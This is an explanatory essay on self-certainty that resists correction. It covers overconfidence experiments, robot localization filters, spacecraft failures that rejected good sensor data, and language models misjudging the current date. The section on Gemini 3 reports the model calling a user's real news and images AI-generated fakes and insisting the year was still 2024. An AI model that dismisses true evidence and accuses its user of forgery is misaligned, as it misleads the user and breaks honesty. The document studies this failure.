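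Seventy-nine of the men had overestimated their rank, by about 30 percentiles on average. The experimenters advised everyone to start with a guess of zero. Compared with that first guess, the overconfident men's next three guesses were too low by 3.7, 4.2 and 4.5. In other rounds, the score depended on the first guess, not later ones, so a bad later guess could not lower it. The error in those rounds shrank from 3.4 to 3.0. The men who underestimated their rank guessed 2.8 too high, then reduced that error to 1.3.

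The same men took part in both kinds of round, so differences in intelligence can't explain the drift. But the drift is small, and most of the overconfident men's error appeared with the first score, before any feedback loop could begin.

The total error was also about 40% smaller than the theory predicts, largely because participants changed their minds about themselves. The overconfident men's average overestimate fell from 29 to about 17 percentiles during the session, although nearly four in five of them remained overconfident. Götte and Kozakiewicz then ran the task with 155 men whose scores depended on another person's IQ rank. Men who overrated that person made smaller errors about the hidden number than men who overrated themselves, and 27% of them ended with an accurate view of the person's rank, compared with 18% of the self-overraters who ended with an accurate view of their own.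 Pride therefore seems to sustain the false belief, but some misattribution occurs without it.

An earlier paper, *How Do Expectations Affect Learning About Fundamentals?* (Marray, Krishna and Tang, 2020), found misattribution but no spiral. It analysed 189 people who took five short reasoning tests online. A computer marked the tests and credited only half of the correct answers. Participants knew that some marks were withheld, but not how many. After each test they bid for a chance to take another one with fair marking, and their bids revealed how well they thought they had done. After the first test, the overconfident participants believed on average that the marker credited about 31% of their correct answers, and the others believed that it credited about 76%. After the fifth test the figures were 31% and 72%. Further rounds had no significant effect on these beliefs in either group,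 even among the overconfident people who never seemed to revise their view of themselves.

Marray and colleagues take this as evidence against the theory's account of learning, but their test of the spiral was weak. The spiral starts only if participants who think the marker is harsh try less hard and so earn fewer marks. Each test had eight questions and each mark was worth five cents, so effort may barely have changed. If effort is fixed, the theory predicts one large error and then no further movement, which is roughly what they found. They also counted people with accurate views of themselves as underconfident, which makes the comparison less clear.

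The experiment in *Mental Models and Endogenous Learning* (Özyılmaz, 2023) comes closest to the theory's assumption of certainty. After an IQ test, 124 participants assigned probabilities to five possible scores. Forty-two of them (34%) put all the probability on scores above their true one. The participants then managed an investment project of unknown quality for 1,000 periods, with profits that depended on the project's quality, their investment and their IQ score. To prevent calculation errors, Özyılmaz showed them what the results so far implied about the project's quality for each possible score.

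As predicted, the overconfident participants invested less and less, and ended well below the best level. The theory also predicts a worse decline for people whose feedback comes from their own investments than for people whose feedback comes from a fixed investment of 100, but the first group's decline was no worse. Overconfidence fell in both groups, and it appeared to fall more in the group that learned from its own investments, though the difference was not statistically significant. If that difference was real, it would explain why the spiral failed to appear.

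These people had given their true score a probability of zero, which Bayes' rule can never raise. Either they were less certain than their answers suggested, or people abandon a belief about themselves when it stops working. All three experiments support the theory's first step, that overconfident people blame something outside themselves. The evidence that the error then reinforces itself comes from one experiment, where the effect was modest.

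*Epistemic Traps* (2026) illustrates the theory with agents built on language models. The experimenters wrote the agents' fixed beliefs into the prompt. This can show how a model behaves when told to treat a belief as settled, which leaves it little choice but to blame bad results on something else. It is not evidence that language models hold such beliefs unprompted. To test that, an experimenter would have to let the model form its own view of its ability, give it results that either its own errors or its surroundings could explain, and see whether it revised its view of itself or of its surroundings.

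### Blaming teammates

The external factor can also be another person's ability. A manager who overrates herself expects more from her team than it delivers and concludes that her staff are weaker than she thought. She takes back work that they would have done better, the team's results fall, and she thinks even less of them. Heidhues and colleagues compare this to what management researchers call the "set-up-to-fail syndrome", in which a disappointed manager tightens control and assigns duller tasks, and the employee loses motivation and does worse work. The manager's belief about the employee then partly comes true, whereas the farmer's soil stays as rich as before.

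The evidence that people blame teammates is mixed. Götte and Kozakiewicz describe an experiment by Coutts and colleagues (2019) in which people revised their beliefs about themselves more favourably than their beliefs about their teammates, but did not attribute bad results to the teammate. An agent that is certain of its ability has to attribute any shortfall to someone or something else, but a person can also give up part of a flattering belief, as many participants in Bonn did.

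### When agents can change their minds about themselves

*Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021) shows why overconfidence might persist even if people do abandon failing beliefs about themselves. Ba's agent uses one model at a time. It switches to a rival model only when the data so far are much more likely under the rival than under its current model, say ten times as likely.

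In Ba's example, an artist chooses an effort of 0, 1 or 2, and higher effort costs him more. Average sales equal the sum of effort and talent, multiplied by demand. His true talent is 1 and true demand is 2, so his best effort is 1. The rival model uses the correct value for his talent.

An overconfident artist thinks his talent is 2, when it is actually 1. He blames poor sales on low demand, so he cuts his effort, eventually to zero. His sales are then $(0+1) \times 2 = 2$, which is his effort plus his talent, multiplied by the true demand of 2. He explains them as $(0+2) \times 1$, a talent of 2 facing a demand of 1. Effort would not be worthwhile if demand were 1, so he continues to make none. From then on, his false model predicts his sales exactly as well as the true one, so new data never favour the true model.

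An underconfident artist thinks that his talent is 0. With an effort of 1 he sells 4, so he infers a demand of 4 and raises his effort to 2. He then sells 6, infers a demand of only 3, and goes back to an effort of 1. With a talent of 0, no single level of demand fits both results, but the rival model fits both. Evidence for the rival model builds up until he switches to it, however reluctant he is.

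The overconfident artist might still switch models before his belief about demand settles. Ba shows that the artist's model can survive against every possible rival only if his prior for low demand (a demand of 1) exceeds one divided by the switching threshold. An artist who switches only when the rival is ten times as likely as his current model therefore needs a prior above 10%. This minimum is lower for artists who are more reluctant to switch.

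This asymmetry depends partly on how finely the artist can adjust his effort. If he could choose any level, the underconfident artist would settle at about 1.44 and believe that demand is about 3.39. His expected sales would then match his actual sales, so he too would have no reason to switch. The farmer who underrates her skill settles in the same way. Ba establishes the result for a wide range of cases but not all, so it may explain why overconfidence is common, but it does not prove that underconfidence corrects itself.

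An agent may also consider only those alternatives to its beliefs that still flatter it. *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021), an earlier version of the work, describes a worker whose ability is 1 and whose teammate's ability is 3. He believes that both are 2, and he will consider changing either figure as long as he still ranks himself at least as high as his teammate. His performance reviews average 1 when his beliefs predict 4, which should lead him to lower his estimate of his own ability. But he would then have to lower his estimate of his teammate's ability too, and the team already produces more than he expects, 9 instead of 8. No small change he is willing to make fits the evidence better, so he keeps both false beliefs. If he were willing to rank himself below his teammate, only the correct belief about his own ability would last.

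Ba shows that an agent can also err by comparing its model with many alternatives. If it doesn't demand stronger evidence to compensate, it can abandon even a true model, because one of the alternatives will happen to fit the early data better. An agent that replaces its view of itself after every bad week can therefore end up worse informed than one that is slow to change.

Nina Hestermann and Yves Le Yaouanq (2021) reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Ba about which error lasts. Their agent is unsure of its ability and its environment, learns about both, and can move to a new environment. An overconfident agent blames its surroundings and leaves them too readily, but it gradually corrects its view of itself by seeing how it performs in different places. An underconfident agent overrates its surroundings, so it may stay in a poor environment permanently and never learn how able it is.

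In Ba's model, the artist can change how hard he works but cannot leave his market. This matters because moving can teach someone their own ability. If the farmer knows that soils average 10 and works enough different farms, she will learn her skill from her harvests, provided she began with some doubt about it. If she began with none, she will conclude that she was unlucky with every farm.

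## Certainty about one's own position: robots and spacecraft

A robot's software can store a measure of the uncertainty in its estimate of the robot's position. Engineers had to make this uncertainty explicit because a mobile robot measures everything from where it stands. If the position estimate is off by a metre, everything the robot adds to its map will be off by a metre too. If the stored uncertainty is too small, the software may discard or misinterpret good readings. Errors of this kind contributed to the loss of three spacecraft between 2016 and 2023.

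### Estimating the map and the robot together

A robot that knows exactly where it is can map a building by adding each measured distance to its own position, and a robot with a finished map can work out its position from what it sees. In an unfamiliar building, a robot has neither a known position nor a map, so it has to estimate both at once, a task engineers call simultaneous localization and mapping, or SLAM.

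Early researchers estimated the positions of the robot and the landmarks separately, as though the errors in the two estimates were unrelated. In the late 1980s, as Julier and Uhlmann recount in *A Counter Example to the Theory of Simultaneous Localization and Map Building*, Smith, Self and Cheeseman showed that these errors are linked and that the software has to track the link.

Suppose a robot on a straight track places itself at 0 metres with a variance of 4, which is a standard deviation of 2 metres. It measures a post 10 metres ahead with a sensor whose variance is 1, so it places the post at 10 metres with a variance of 5. A second reading improves its estimate of the distance to the post, but can't show where on the track the robot and post are. Software that treats the errors in the two positions as independent nevertheless lowers the variance of the robot's position to 2.4 after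 the second reading and 1.4 after the third. With enough readings, the robot would become almost certain of its position without having learned anything about it. The variance correctly stays at 4 if the software records that any error in the robot's position is also an error in the post's.

### How much weight a reading gets

Most navigation software combines its estimate with new readings by means of a Kalman filter. In one dimension, the filter moves the estimate towards the reading by a fraction called the gain:

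$$K = \frac{P}{P+R}, \qquad \text{new estimate} = \text{old estimate} + K\,(\text{reading} - \text{old estimate}).$$

Here $P$ is the variance of the estimate and $R$ is the variance of the measurement. The variance of the new estimate is $(1-K)P$, so every reading reduces the filter's uncertainty, even one that disagrees with the estimate.

Suppose a robot estimates its position as 0, a sensor measures it as 10, and $R = 1$. The robot's new estimate then depends almost entirely on $P$.

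| | Unsure of its position ($P = 25$) | Sure of its position ($P = 0.04$) |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| New estimate | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| Largest difference a three-sigma gate allows | 15.3 | 3.1 |
| New estimate with the gate | 9.6 | 0 |

The last two rows add a rejection gate, a rule that discards a measurement if it differs too much from what the state estimate predicts. A three-sigma gate allows a difference of up to three standard deviations, or $3\sqrt{P+R}$. The robot that is sure of its position discards the reading of 10 and every later one like it.

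Without the gate, the filter would eventually correct its estimate. A variance of 0.04 gives the old estimate the weight of 25 readings, so after 25 readings of 10 the estimate would be 5. With the gate, the estimate stays at 0 for as long as $P$ stays small. Most filters increase $P$ whenever the robot moves, because movement adds uncertainty, and this slowly widens the gate. But if each step adds 0.01 to $P$, the robot has to take about 1,000 steps before the gate accepts a reading of 10.

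The gate's logic is sound if the variance $P$ is right. A robot whose true variance is 0.04 would get a reading this far out less than once in a billion billion tries, so even a very rare sensor fault is a better explanation. The mistake is in $P$. If it is too small, the gate attributes the robot's own error to the sensor, much as the overconfident farmer blames her soil for her own error.

### How a filter becomes too sure of its heading

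If a robot and its whole map were turned by ten degrees about some point, every landmark would still be at the same distance from the robot and in the same direction relative to its front, so none of its readings would change. A robot that can only measure landmarks relative to itself therefore can't determine which way it faces in the world, or where its map as a whole belongs. In a correct filter, the uncertainty about both would never fall below its starting level.

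The standard filter for SLAM does become surer of the robot's position. Kalman's equations need straight-line relationships between the unknown quantities and the readings, but directions and distances follow curves. The extended Kalman filter therefore linearizes, replacing each curve with its tangent at the current estimate. The tangent changes with the estimate, so tangents taken at different moments are slightly inconsistent with each other.

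Suppose the robot first places a landmark 100 metres straight ahead. If its heading is wrong by one degree, the landmark's true position is 1.75 metres to the side, and the filter stores this relationship between the two errors. Later readings move the landmark's estimated distance to 101 metres. At that distance, 1.75 metres to the side is only 0.99 degrees. The filter now calculates that a one-degree heading error would make the landmark appear 0.01 degrees away from the predicted direction. In reality, the landmark would appear in exactly the predicted direction. The filter therefore treats each sighting as a very weak compass reading, and each one slightly reduces the uncertainty it reports about heading.

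Julier and Uhlmann found this fault in 2001. They simulated a parked vehicle whose heading was uncertain by 5 degrees, repeatedly measuring one beacon about 120 metres away. By the end, the uncertainty had fallen to about 1.2 degrees, with the variance below 6% of its starting value, even though the vehicle had received no information about its heading. They also proved that assuming noisier sensors, the usual way to make a filter's estimates more cautious, does not remove the fault.

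In a second simulation, a vehicle drove in circles among five beacons. Its errors stayed within the filter's stated bounds for the first 3,000 time steps but exceeded them before step 5,000, so the map had become inconsistent. Julier and Uhlmann suggest that other researchers had missed the problem because most published runs lasted only a few hundred steps. The few long runs used a compass, which supplies the missing heading information and so hides most of the fault.

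Song, Zhao and Huang (2024), in *Affine EKF*, describe how researchers then narrowed down the cause. Tim Bailey and others confirmed in simulations that the standard filter always became overconfident eventually, as did filters that approximated the curves better. The problem disappeared when the filter took its tangents at the true positions. No real robot can do this, because it doesn't know the true positions, but the result showed that the changing estimates caused the overconfidence. Guoquan Huang, Anastasios Mourikis and Stergios Roumeliotis then explained the fault in terms of observability, meaning what the readings could reveal in principle. On a flat floor, the readings cannot determine three things: the position of the whole map in two directions, and its rotation. The linearized filter treats only the position as undetermined, because its mismatched tangents make the readings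 appear to determine the rotation.

Methods other than Kalman filters can also be overconfident. FastSLAM tracks many possible paths of the robot instead of a single estimate with a variance. In *Consistency of the FastSLAM algorithm*, Bailey, Nieto and Nebot (2006) found that FastSLAM also understates its uncertainty in the long run, regardless of how many paths it tracks or how many landmarks there are.

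### Repairs to the filter

The "first-estimates" filter keeps the tangents from disagreeing by always linearizing at its first estimate of each quantity. This removes the false compass readings, but if the first estimate was poor, the filter keeps using a poor approximation. A related method chooses the most accurate tangent points that still leave the rotation undetermined. Song and colleagues object that both methods lose accuracy because they linearize at artificial values instead of the best current estimates.

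Another approach keeps the robot at the centre of the map and treats the outside world's frame of reference as one more uncertain quantity. This also leaves the rotation between the robot and the outside world undetermined. However, the software has to update every landmark's position whenever the robot moves, so errors in measuring the movement spread to the whole map.

Barrau and Bonnabel (2016), in *An EKF-SLAM algorithm with consistency properties*, instead changed how the filter records errors. The standard filter records a landmark's error as the true position $p$ minus the estimated position $\hat p$. Their "invariant" filter also subtracts whatever part of that difference an error in heading would cause by itself:

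$$\xi = p - \hat p - (\theta - \hat\theta)\, J \hat p,$$

where $\theta$ is the true heading, $\hat\theta$ is the estimated one, and $J$ turns an arrow by 90 degrees. In the example above, a one-degree error displaces the landmark by 1.75 metres if the filter places it at 100 metres, and by 1.76 metres if it places it at 101. The subtraction removes the right amount in both cases. A small turn of the whole map then always appears as an error in heading and nothing else, wherever the landmarks seem to be, and the filter never mistakes a landmark for a compass. Barrau and Bonnabel prove that the filter's information about such turns can't grow.

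They tested it on a simulated robot that drove ten times around a loop 15 metres across, past 20 landmarks. Over 50 runs, they divided the actual squared errors by those each filter predicted, a ratio that should be about 1. The invariant filter's ratio stayed close to 1. The ratios were between 1 and 1.7 for the filter with carefully chosen tangent points and for the one that linearizes at the true positions, which a real robot can't know. The standard filter predicted errors that were far too small. In one run they plot, its heading error left the range that should have contained it 99% of the time, while that range kept shrinking. The invariant filter also estimated position and heading much more accurately than the standard filter, because a filter with the wrong variances weights its readings wrongly.

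The invariant filter relies on a special mathematical structure that engineers have to find anew for each problem. Song and colleagues, and Hao, Tian and He (2025) in *A Transformation-based Consistent Estimation Framework*, later looked for a general method. They independently found much the same condition, that a filter avoids this kind of false information if the changes its sensors cannot detect take the same form in its equations whatever the current estimate. Both papers give a procedure for rewriting an ordinary filter to meet this condition. Hao and colleagues apply theirs to groups of robots that locate one another, to the tracking of several targets, and to navigation by camera and motion sensor.

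These repairs remove one source of false certainty. A filter will still be too certain if its designer assumed that its sensors are better than they are, and a robot still needs a compass, a satellite signal or some other outside reading to find north.

### The kidnapped robot

A robot can also have a well-founded, high-confidence estimate of its position that suddenly becomes wrong. In the kidnapped-robot problem, someone picks up a robot that has correctly determined its location and puts it down elsewhere. Its wheels haven't turned, so its software calculates that it is still in the old place.

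Many indoor robots represent their position as a large set of guesses, a method called Monte Carlo localization. Suppose a robot has a map and 1,000 guesses. When it moves, the software moves every guess by the same amount, plus a little random error. When it takes a reading, the software scores each guess by how well it fits that reading, then draws a new set of 1,000 from the old one, picking high-scoring guesses more often. After a few rounds, nearly all the guesses are close to the true position.

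If someone carries the robot to another room, all 1,000 guesses will be in the wrong room. The robot draws each new set by copying existing guesses, so none will appear in the right room, however badly the existing ones predict the readings. In effect, the robot gives its true position a credence of zero, and no updating can raise it.

The usual remedy is to scatter some new guesses at random over the whole map. Sebastian Thrun, Wolfram Burgard and Dieter Fox's textbook *Probabilistic Robotics* (2005) gives a rule for how many. The software keeps two running averages of how well its guesses predict the readings, one over a short period and one over a long period. The share of guesses that it replaces with random ones is

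$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\text{short-term average}}{\text{long-term average}}\right).$$

As long as the robot predicts its readings as well as usual, the software scatters almost none of its 1,000 guesses. If the short-term average falls to a tenth of the long-term one, it scatters 900 of them. In a building with 300 distinguishable places, about three of those will land in the robot's actual place. These predict the next readings far better than the others, so the software makes many copies of them. The short-term average then recovers and the scattering stops.

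The scattering rule treats failed predictions as a sign that the robot may not be where it seems to be, whereas a rejection gate treats them as a sensor error. But if a crowd blocks the robot's view for long enough, the software will scatter good guesses unnecessarily, and in a building with several identical rooms its position estimate may settle in the wrong one. Averaging gives some protection against briefer disturbances, because a single bad reading lowers the short-term average only a little.

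### Hitomi

The satellite Hitomi had a Kalman filter with a gate. Its gyroscopes measured how fast it was turning, and the software added up their readings to calculate its orientation. A small constant error in a gyroscope also adds up, so the filter estimated that error by comparing the calculated orientation with the star tracker's measurement.

After each turn towards a new target, the filter restarted with a high gain so that it would settle quickly and leave more time for observing. This made its estimate of the gyroscope error jump at first, until further star-tracker readings brought it back down. At about 4:10 a.m. Japanese time on 26 March 2016, the tracker found its stars and the estimate jumped, but the tracker lost them almost at once. With no readings to correct it, the estimate stayed at 21.7 degrees an hour, and the software calculated that the motionless satellite was rotating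 at about that rate.

According to JAXA's reconstruction, the tracker was working again about four minutes later. At 21.7 degrees an hour, the calculated orientation drifts by one degree in under three minutes, so the tracker's correct readings were already outside the one-degree limit, and the software kept rejecting them. Meanwhile, to cancel the rotation it had calculated, the software changed the speed of the satellite's reaction wheels, which turned the satellite. Hitomi was now actually rotating, while the software calculated that it was holding still.

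Hitomi's software had a separate check for whether the satellite was facing the Sun, as its solar panels required. But the check used the calculated orientation, not the Sun sensor, so it could not reveal an error in that orientation. When a ground station last received data, the satellite was pointing about 123 degrees away from the Sun.

This rotation was too slow to damage anything. One full turn would have taken more than 16 hours, and JAXA calculates that the solar panels could withstand about 150 degrees a second. The satellite broke up because of a second mistake. The wheels had been absorbing momentum for almost six hours and were near their limit. A magnetic device normally removes this momentum, but it does not work properly when the software is wrong about the satellite's orientation. The software therefore switched to a safe mode that uses thrusters. Four weeks earlier, operators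 had sent the satellite new thruster settings that nobody had tested in a simulator. Someone had failed to convert several negative numbers in them to positive ones. As a result, the thrusters sped up the rotation instead of stopping it, until the solar panels and the boom that held one of the instruments broke off.

The thruster settings also described the satellite itself, since they recorded how each thruster would turn it. The software took both the settings and the satellite's orientation as given.

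According to JAXA's report, the designers trusted the calculated orientation over the tracker because star trackers produce occasional bad readings, while the gyroscopes are fairly accurate even without a tracker. They also expected that people on the ground could deal with anything unusual. They had considered an automatic alarm for when the tracker's readings stopped reaching the filter, but left it to the operators to notice, and the operators did not receive clear enough instructions. Hitomi's tracker was also new and had already had 19 incidents since the launch. In those incidents, however, it had stopped supplying usable readings rather than supplying wrong ones.

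### Schiaparelli

Schiaparelli's software accepted the good measurement but misinterpreted it. *EXOMARS 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017) reports the findings of the European Space Agency's inquiry. When the lander's parachute opened above Mars on 19 October 2016, the lander swung faster than its gyroscopes could measure. The gyroscopes set a flag to show that they had reached their limit. While it was set, the software calculated the lander's orientation as if it were turning steadily at the maximum rate, when it was actually swinging back and forth. The engineers had expected the flag to last 15 milliseconds, but it lasted much longer. By the time it cleared, the calculated orientation was wrong by about 165 degrees, so the lander appeared to be almost upside down.

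The swinging soon died away, and the lander descended normally under its parachute. Its radar came on and correctly measured the distance to the ground. To convert that distance $d$ into an altitude, the software multiplied it by the cosine of the angle $\theta$ between the radar's direction and straight down:

$$\text{altitude} = d \cos\theta.$$

When a lander hangs upright, $\theta$ is close to zero and the altitude is about equal to the distance. When $\theta = 165°$, the cosine is −0.97, so a distance of 4 kilometres gives an altitude of −3.9 kilometres, which is below the surface of Mars.

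The software detected that the radar and the gyroscope-based estimate had disagreed for more than five seconds. It was programmed to use the radar anyway in this case, because the lander could not land without it, but it also kept the calculated orientation. It determined that the lander was low enough to drop its parachute, and then low enough to switch off its thrusters, which fired for 3 seconds instead of the planned 30, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*. The lander fell from about 3.7 kilometres and hit the ground at about 540 kilometres an hour.

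The designers had prepared for a faulty radar but not for a faulty orientation estimate, which Tolker-Nielsen says the software's checks "considered perfect". Yet the lander was receiving radar echoes from the ground, which would have been impossible if it had really been upside down with its radar pointing at the sky.

Besides false certainty, the inquiry blames an unrealistic model of the parachute and poor testing of the gyroscope unit. It judges that the landing would probably have succeeded if the flag had lasted only 15 milliseconds. But it also says the lander might have been able to land despite the gyroscope error, because the radar could have helped to work out which way was down.

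### Hakuto-R

The Japanese company ispace tried to land its first Hakuto-R spacecraft on the Moon in April 2023. For most of the descent, the altitude the software calculated from the lander's motion matched a laser altimeter's readings. Then, as ispace (2023) explains, the lander crossed the rim of a crater, where the ground dropped by about 3 kilometres. The altimeter correctly showed a sudden increase in altitude. The software was not designed to handle such a jump, so it treated the altimeter as broken and ignored it for the rest of the flight.

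The lander slowed as planned and came almost to a stop about 5 kilometres up, where its software calculated that it had reached the surface. It kept descending at about a metre a second until its fuel ran out, then fell and hit the ground at more than 100 metres a second. The cliff accounts for only about 3 of the 5 kilometres, and ispace does not explain the rest. Some of it may be drift in the software's altitude estimate, which it could no longer correct without the altimeter.

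The lander's mistake was partly about the Moon, because altitude depends on the height of the ground as well as the lander's position, and the height of the ground below it had changed. The software could still have checked whether its own altitude estimate was wrong, but its designers had programmed it to treat any large mismatch as a sensor failure. Ryo Ujiie, ispace's chief technology officer, told SpaceNews that they had done this on purpose, to protect the lander if a sensor did fail. They had planned for a landing on a plain with few craters. The company later moved the landing site into the crater Atlas, and its simulations did not cover the new route well enough.

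### When software should doubt its own estimate

In all three accidents, a working instrument supplied a correct measurement that could have exposed the error, but the software used it differently.

| | What the software took as settled | What it did with the good measurement | What it wrongly concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitomi | Its calculated orientation | Rejected the star tracker | The satellite was holding still |
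| Schiaparelli | Its calculated orientation | Accepted the radar distance but converted it with the wrong angle | The lander was below ground |
| Hakuto-R | Its calculated altitude | Rejected the altimeter | The lander was on the surface |

Rejecting a measurement and misreading one call for different remedies. A looser gate might have saved Hitomi's orientation and Hakuto-R's landing, but it wouldn't have helped Schiaparelli, whose software had already accepted the radar data and needed a check on the result. Tolker-Nielsen recommends several simple checks: an altitude can't be negative, it can't go from 3.7 kilometres to below zero in a second, and a descending lander can't accelerate downwards faster than gravity would make it. These checks don't use an estimate of the lander's orientation, so an error in that estimate doesn't affect them.

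JAXA recommends limiting how long software may reject star-tracker readings that disagree with the orientation it has calculated. Suppose one reading in 100 is bad, independently of the others, and the calculated orientation is badly wrong one time in 10,000. After one mismatch, a bad reading is 100 times as likely as a bad orientation, so the software is right to reject the reading. After two in a row, the explanations are equally likely, and after three, a bad orientation is 100 times as likely. Hitomi's tracker could supply four readings a second, so three mismatches could accumulate in under a second. A gate that tests each reading separately doesn't use the agreement among rejected readings, so it can go on rejecting them for hours.

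The calculation fails if the sensor breaks and stays broken, which is what worried ispace's designers. A broken altimeter can give the same wrong reading a thousand times, so repeated readings can't show whether the sensor or the estimate is wrong. The software needs evidence that depends on neither. JAXA recommends that when a satellite can't use its star tracker, it should check its orientation against the Sun sensor or the power from its solar panels. Hitomi's power had dropped within two hours of the first error because its panels no longer faced the Sun.

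Both kinds of check have drawbacks that the designers had been trying to avoid. Hitomi's Sun sensor was accurate over a narrower range of angles than the satellite's observations required, so relying on it might have sent a healthy satellite into safe mode and interrupted its work. JAXA found that the project had set detailed requirements for good observing conditions but few for safety. For Hakuto-R, ispace promised to change the software and simulate the landing under a wider range of conditions.

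The company's second lander, Resilience, crashed on the Moon in June 2025. Scientific American's *A Japanese Spacecraft Has Crash-Landed on the Moon—Again* reports that ispace lost contact with it 192 metres above the surface, when it was descending faster than expected. This time, ispace (2025) found that the laser rangefinder itself was at fault. It supplied valid measurements too late for the lander to slow down enough, and the company found no fault in the guidance software. The company plans to reconsider its choice of landing sensors and test them more thoroughly.

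## Certainty about one's own date and situation: language models

A language model can be wrong about the current date. It learns from text that stops at a cut-off date, and people then use it for months or years. Unless someone gives it the date or a search tool, it has to infer how much time has passed. Several models, most visibly Google's Gemini, have instead assumed that no time had passed since their training data ended, and have dismissed true reports of later events as fakes.

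### Knowing the world but not one's place in it

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), the philosopher John Perry follows a trail of spilled sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. He already knows that somebody is making a mess, but he stops to fix the sack only when he realizes, after several circuits, that he is the shopper he is looking for.

Perry gained a self-locating belief, a belief about who, where or when one is, not about what the world is like. David Lewis, in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979), imagines two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is, and further facts about the world would not help, because both gods would know those too. Lewis therefore distributes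 credence over positions within possible worlds, where each position consists of a world, an individual and a time.

A language model could know everything that happened up to December 2024 and still not know today's date. It can also be uncertain about its situation. Suppose a company runs one model in a million conversations, 10,000 of which are tests. Even if the model knows these figures, it doesn't know whether its current conversation is a test. Without other evidence, it should assign that a probability of 1%.

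### What a model should guess, and what it does guess

Suppose a company releases a model 8 months after its training data end, and people use it evenly over the next 24 months. Each question then arrives 8 to 32 months after the cut-off, so the model's best guess of today's date is the midpoint, 20 months after the cut-off. If the data end at the end of December 2024, that is the end of August 2026. The model should assign a probability of 17% to 2025, 50% to 2026 and 33% to 2027. It can rule out 2024, because nobody could have used it before its data ended.

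OpenAI's GPT-4o comes close to this example. *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates* (2026) puts the cut-off of its training data at 1 October 2023, its release in May 2024 and its retirement from ChatGPT in February 2026. The midpoint of its service was about 18 months after the cut-off, and if it had assumed that the year was still 2023, it would have been wrong throughout that service.

A model may also be unsure when its training data end. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that many models have several partial cut-offs from different phases of training. A model's guess at the date should therefore span a wider range.

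Fine-tuning seems to make language models consistent and much more confident about the year in their training examples, rather than the year in which someone uses them. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026), van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues asked versions of OLMo 2, an open model, for the year in ten different ways. Before fine-tuning, when the models had only learned to continue text, their average answers were between 2011 and 2016, although their data ran to 2023. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, all ten answers were 2023, and the probability the models assigned to their answer had risen from about 6% to between 50% and 60%. When the researchers added 200 to every year in the examples, the model answered 2223.

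The obvious remedy is to state the date in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. After some training with such prompts, a small OLMo 2 model correctly repeated the stated year for 94.6% of the 351 years tested. Van Adrichem and colleagues also measured the year implied by the model's verb tenses. They had it continue phrases such as "In 2030 there" and looked for the first year at which "is" or "will" became more likely than "was". That year matched the stated year only 1.7% of the time. The best of nine Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 models matched 53% of the time. The result shows that a model can repeat the right date while other parts of its behaviour still follow the old one, though the tense of a sentence fragment is weak evidence about decisions.

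A stated date can also affect answers that have nothing to do with time. Many models' software adds the current date to the prompt without showing the user. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) compared six models' test answers under pairs of dates between 2024 and 2026. A median of 6.6% of answers switched between right and wrong. Moving the date by one day switched 4.3%, about as many as changing how many questions were processed at once. Most of the switching is therefore probably due to sensitivity to any small change, not a belief about the date. Two Llama models reacted more strongly to remote dates such as 1963 and 3846, losing up to 36.5 percentage points of accuracy, mostly because they refused to answer.

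### Gemini 3 and Andrej Karpathy

On 17 November 2025, the day before Google released Gemini 3, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried the model. According to BusinessGhana, its training data ended in 2024, and it would not accept that the year was 2025. When Karpathy showed it news articles, images and search results, it replied that he was trying to trick it with AI-generated fakes, and described "dead giveaways" in the images. Karpathy then noticed that he had forgotten to turn on its search tool. With search on, the model confirmed the headlines, apologized and wrote, "My internal clock was wrong."

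The images were real, so Gemini was mistaken about the signs of fakery it saw in them. It had kept its belief about the date and formed false beliefs about the pictures and about Karpathy, much as a spacecraft's rejection gate treats a working sensor as faulty.

The updating may have been perfectly sound. Suppose the year is either 2024 or 2025, and the model sees evidence that would certainly appear if it were 2025, but would appear with a chance of only 1%, as a hoax, if it were not. If the model's prior credence in 2025 is $p$, its new credence should be

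$$\frac{p}{p + 0.01\,(1-p)}.$$

A model with a prior of 0.1% reaches a probability of 9%, so it should still conclude that the evidence is probably a hoax. A model with a prior of 90% reaches 99.9%. Both apply the same rule to the same evidence. The first goes wrong because its prior about itself is indefensible, since nobody could have used the model before its data ended.

This also suggests why searching convinced Gemini when Karpathy's uploads had not. A second piece of evidence, as strong as the first and independent of it, would raise the credence from 9% to 91%. But the uploads all came from one person, and someone willing to forge one article might forge ten, so together they counted for little more than one. The search results came from a different source. They would not have changed a prior of zero, so Gemini's self-certainty in this episode looks more like too narrow a spread of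 probability than a point mass.

### The training data behind date confusion

In 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested models for "date confusion", which *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* defines as Gemini expressing doubt, in its reasoning or its answer, that the year is 2026. The team gave models 800 prompts asking for summaries of documents dated 2026 and used another model to count the responses that expressed this doubt.

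To find the cause, the team took a version of Gemini 3 Flash that had not been fine-tuned and trained it on 10,000 prompts from the training set of Olmo 3, a model without date confusion. One run used answers written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, and another used the original Olmo answers, which came from two other models. Date confusion persisted with Gemini's answers but not with Olmo's. The prompts and the starting model were the same, so the difference came from the answers. Further runs used answers from two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. Across these runs, the trained model tended to show more date confusion when the model supplying the answers showed more, though always less than that model did.

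The team then singled out the 734 prompts for which either Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date.

| The 734 date-related prompts | The other 9,266 prompts | Date confusion afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | Olmo's answers | Yes |
| Olmo's answers | Gemini's answers | No |
| Removed | Gemini's answers | Yes, almost unchanged |

Gemini's answers to these 734 prompts are enough to cause the behaviour. Replacing them with Olmo's answers prevents it, but deleting them hardly helps. Google DeepMind suggests that disbelief about dates fits the character conveyed by the remaining Gemini answers, so the model infers it from them. Another possible explanation is that the filter missed milder examples, and the team could not tell which is right. Either way, Olmo's answers give the model examples of how to treat a date later than its training data, which it lacks when Gemini's answers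 are simply deleted.

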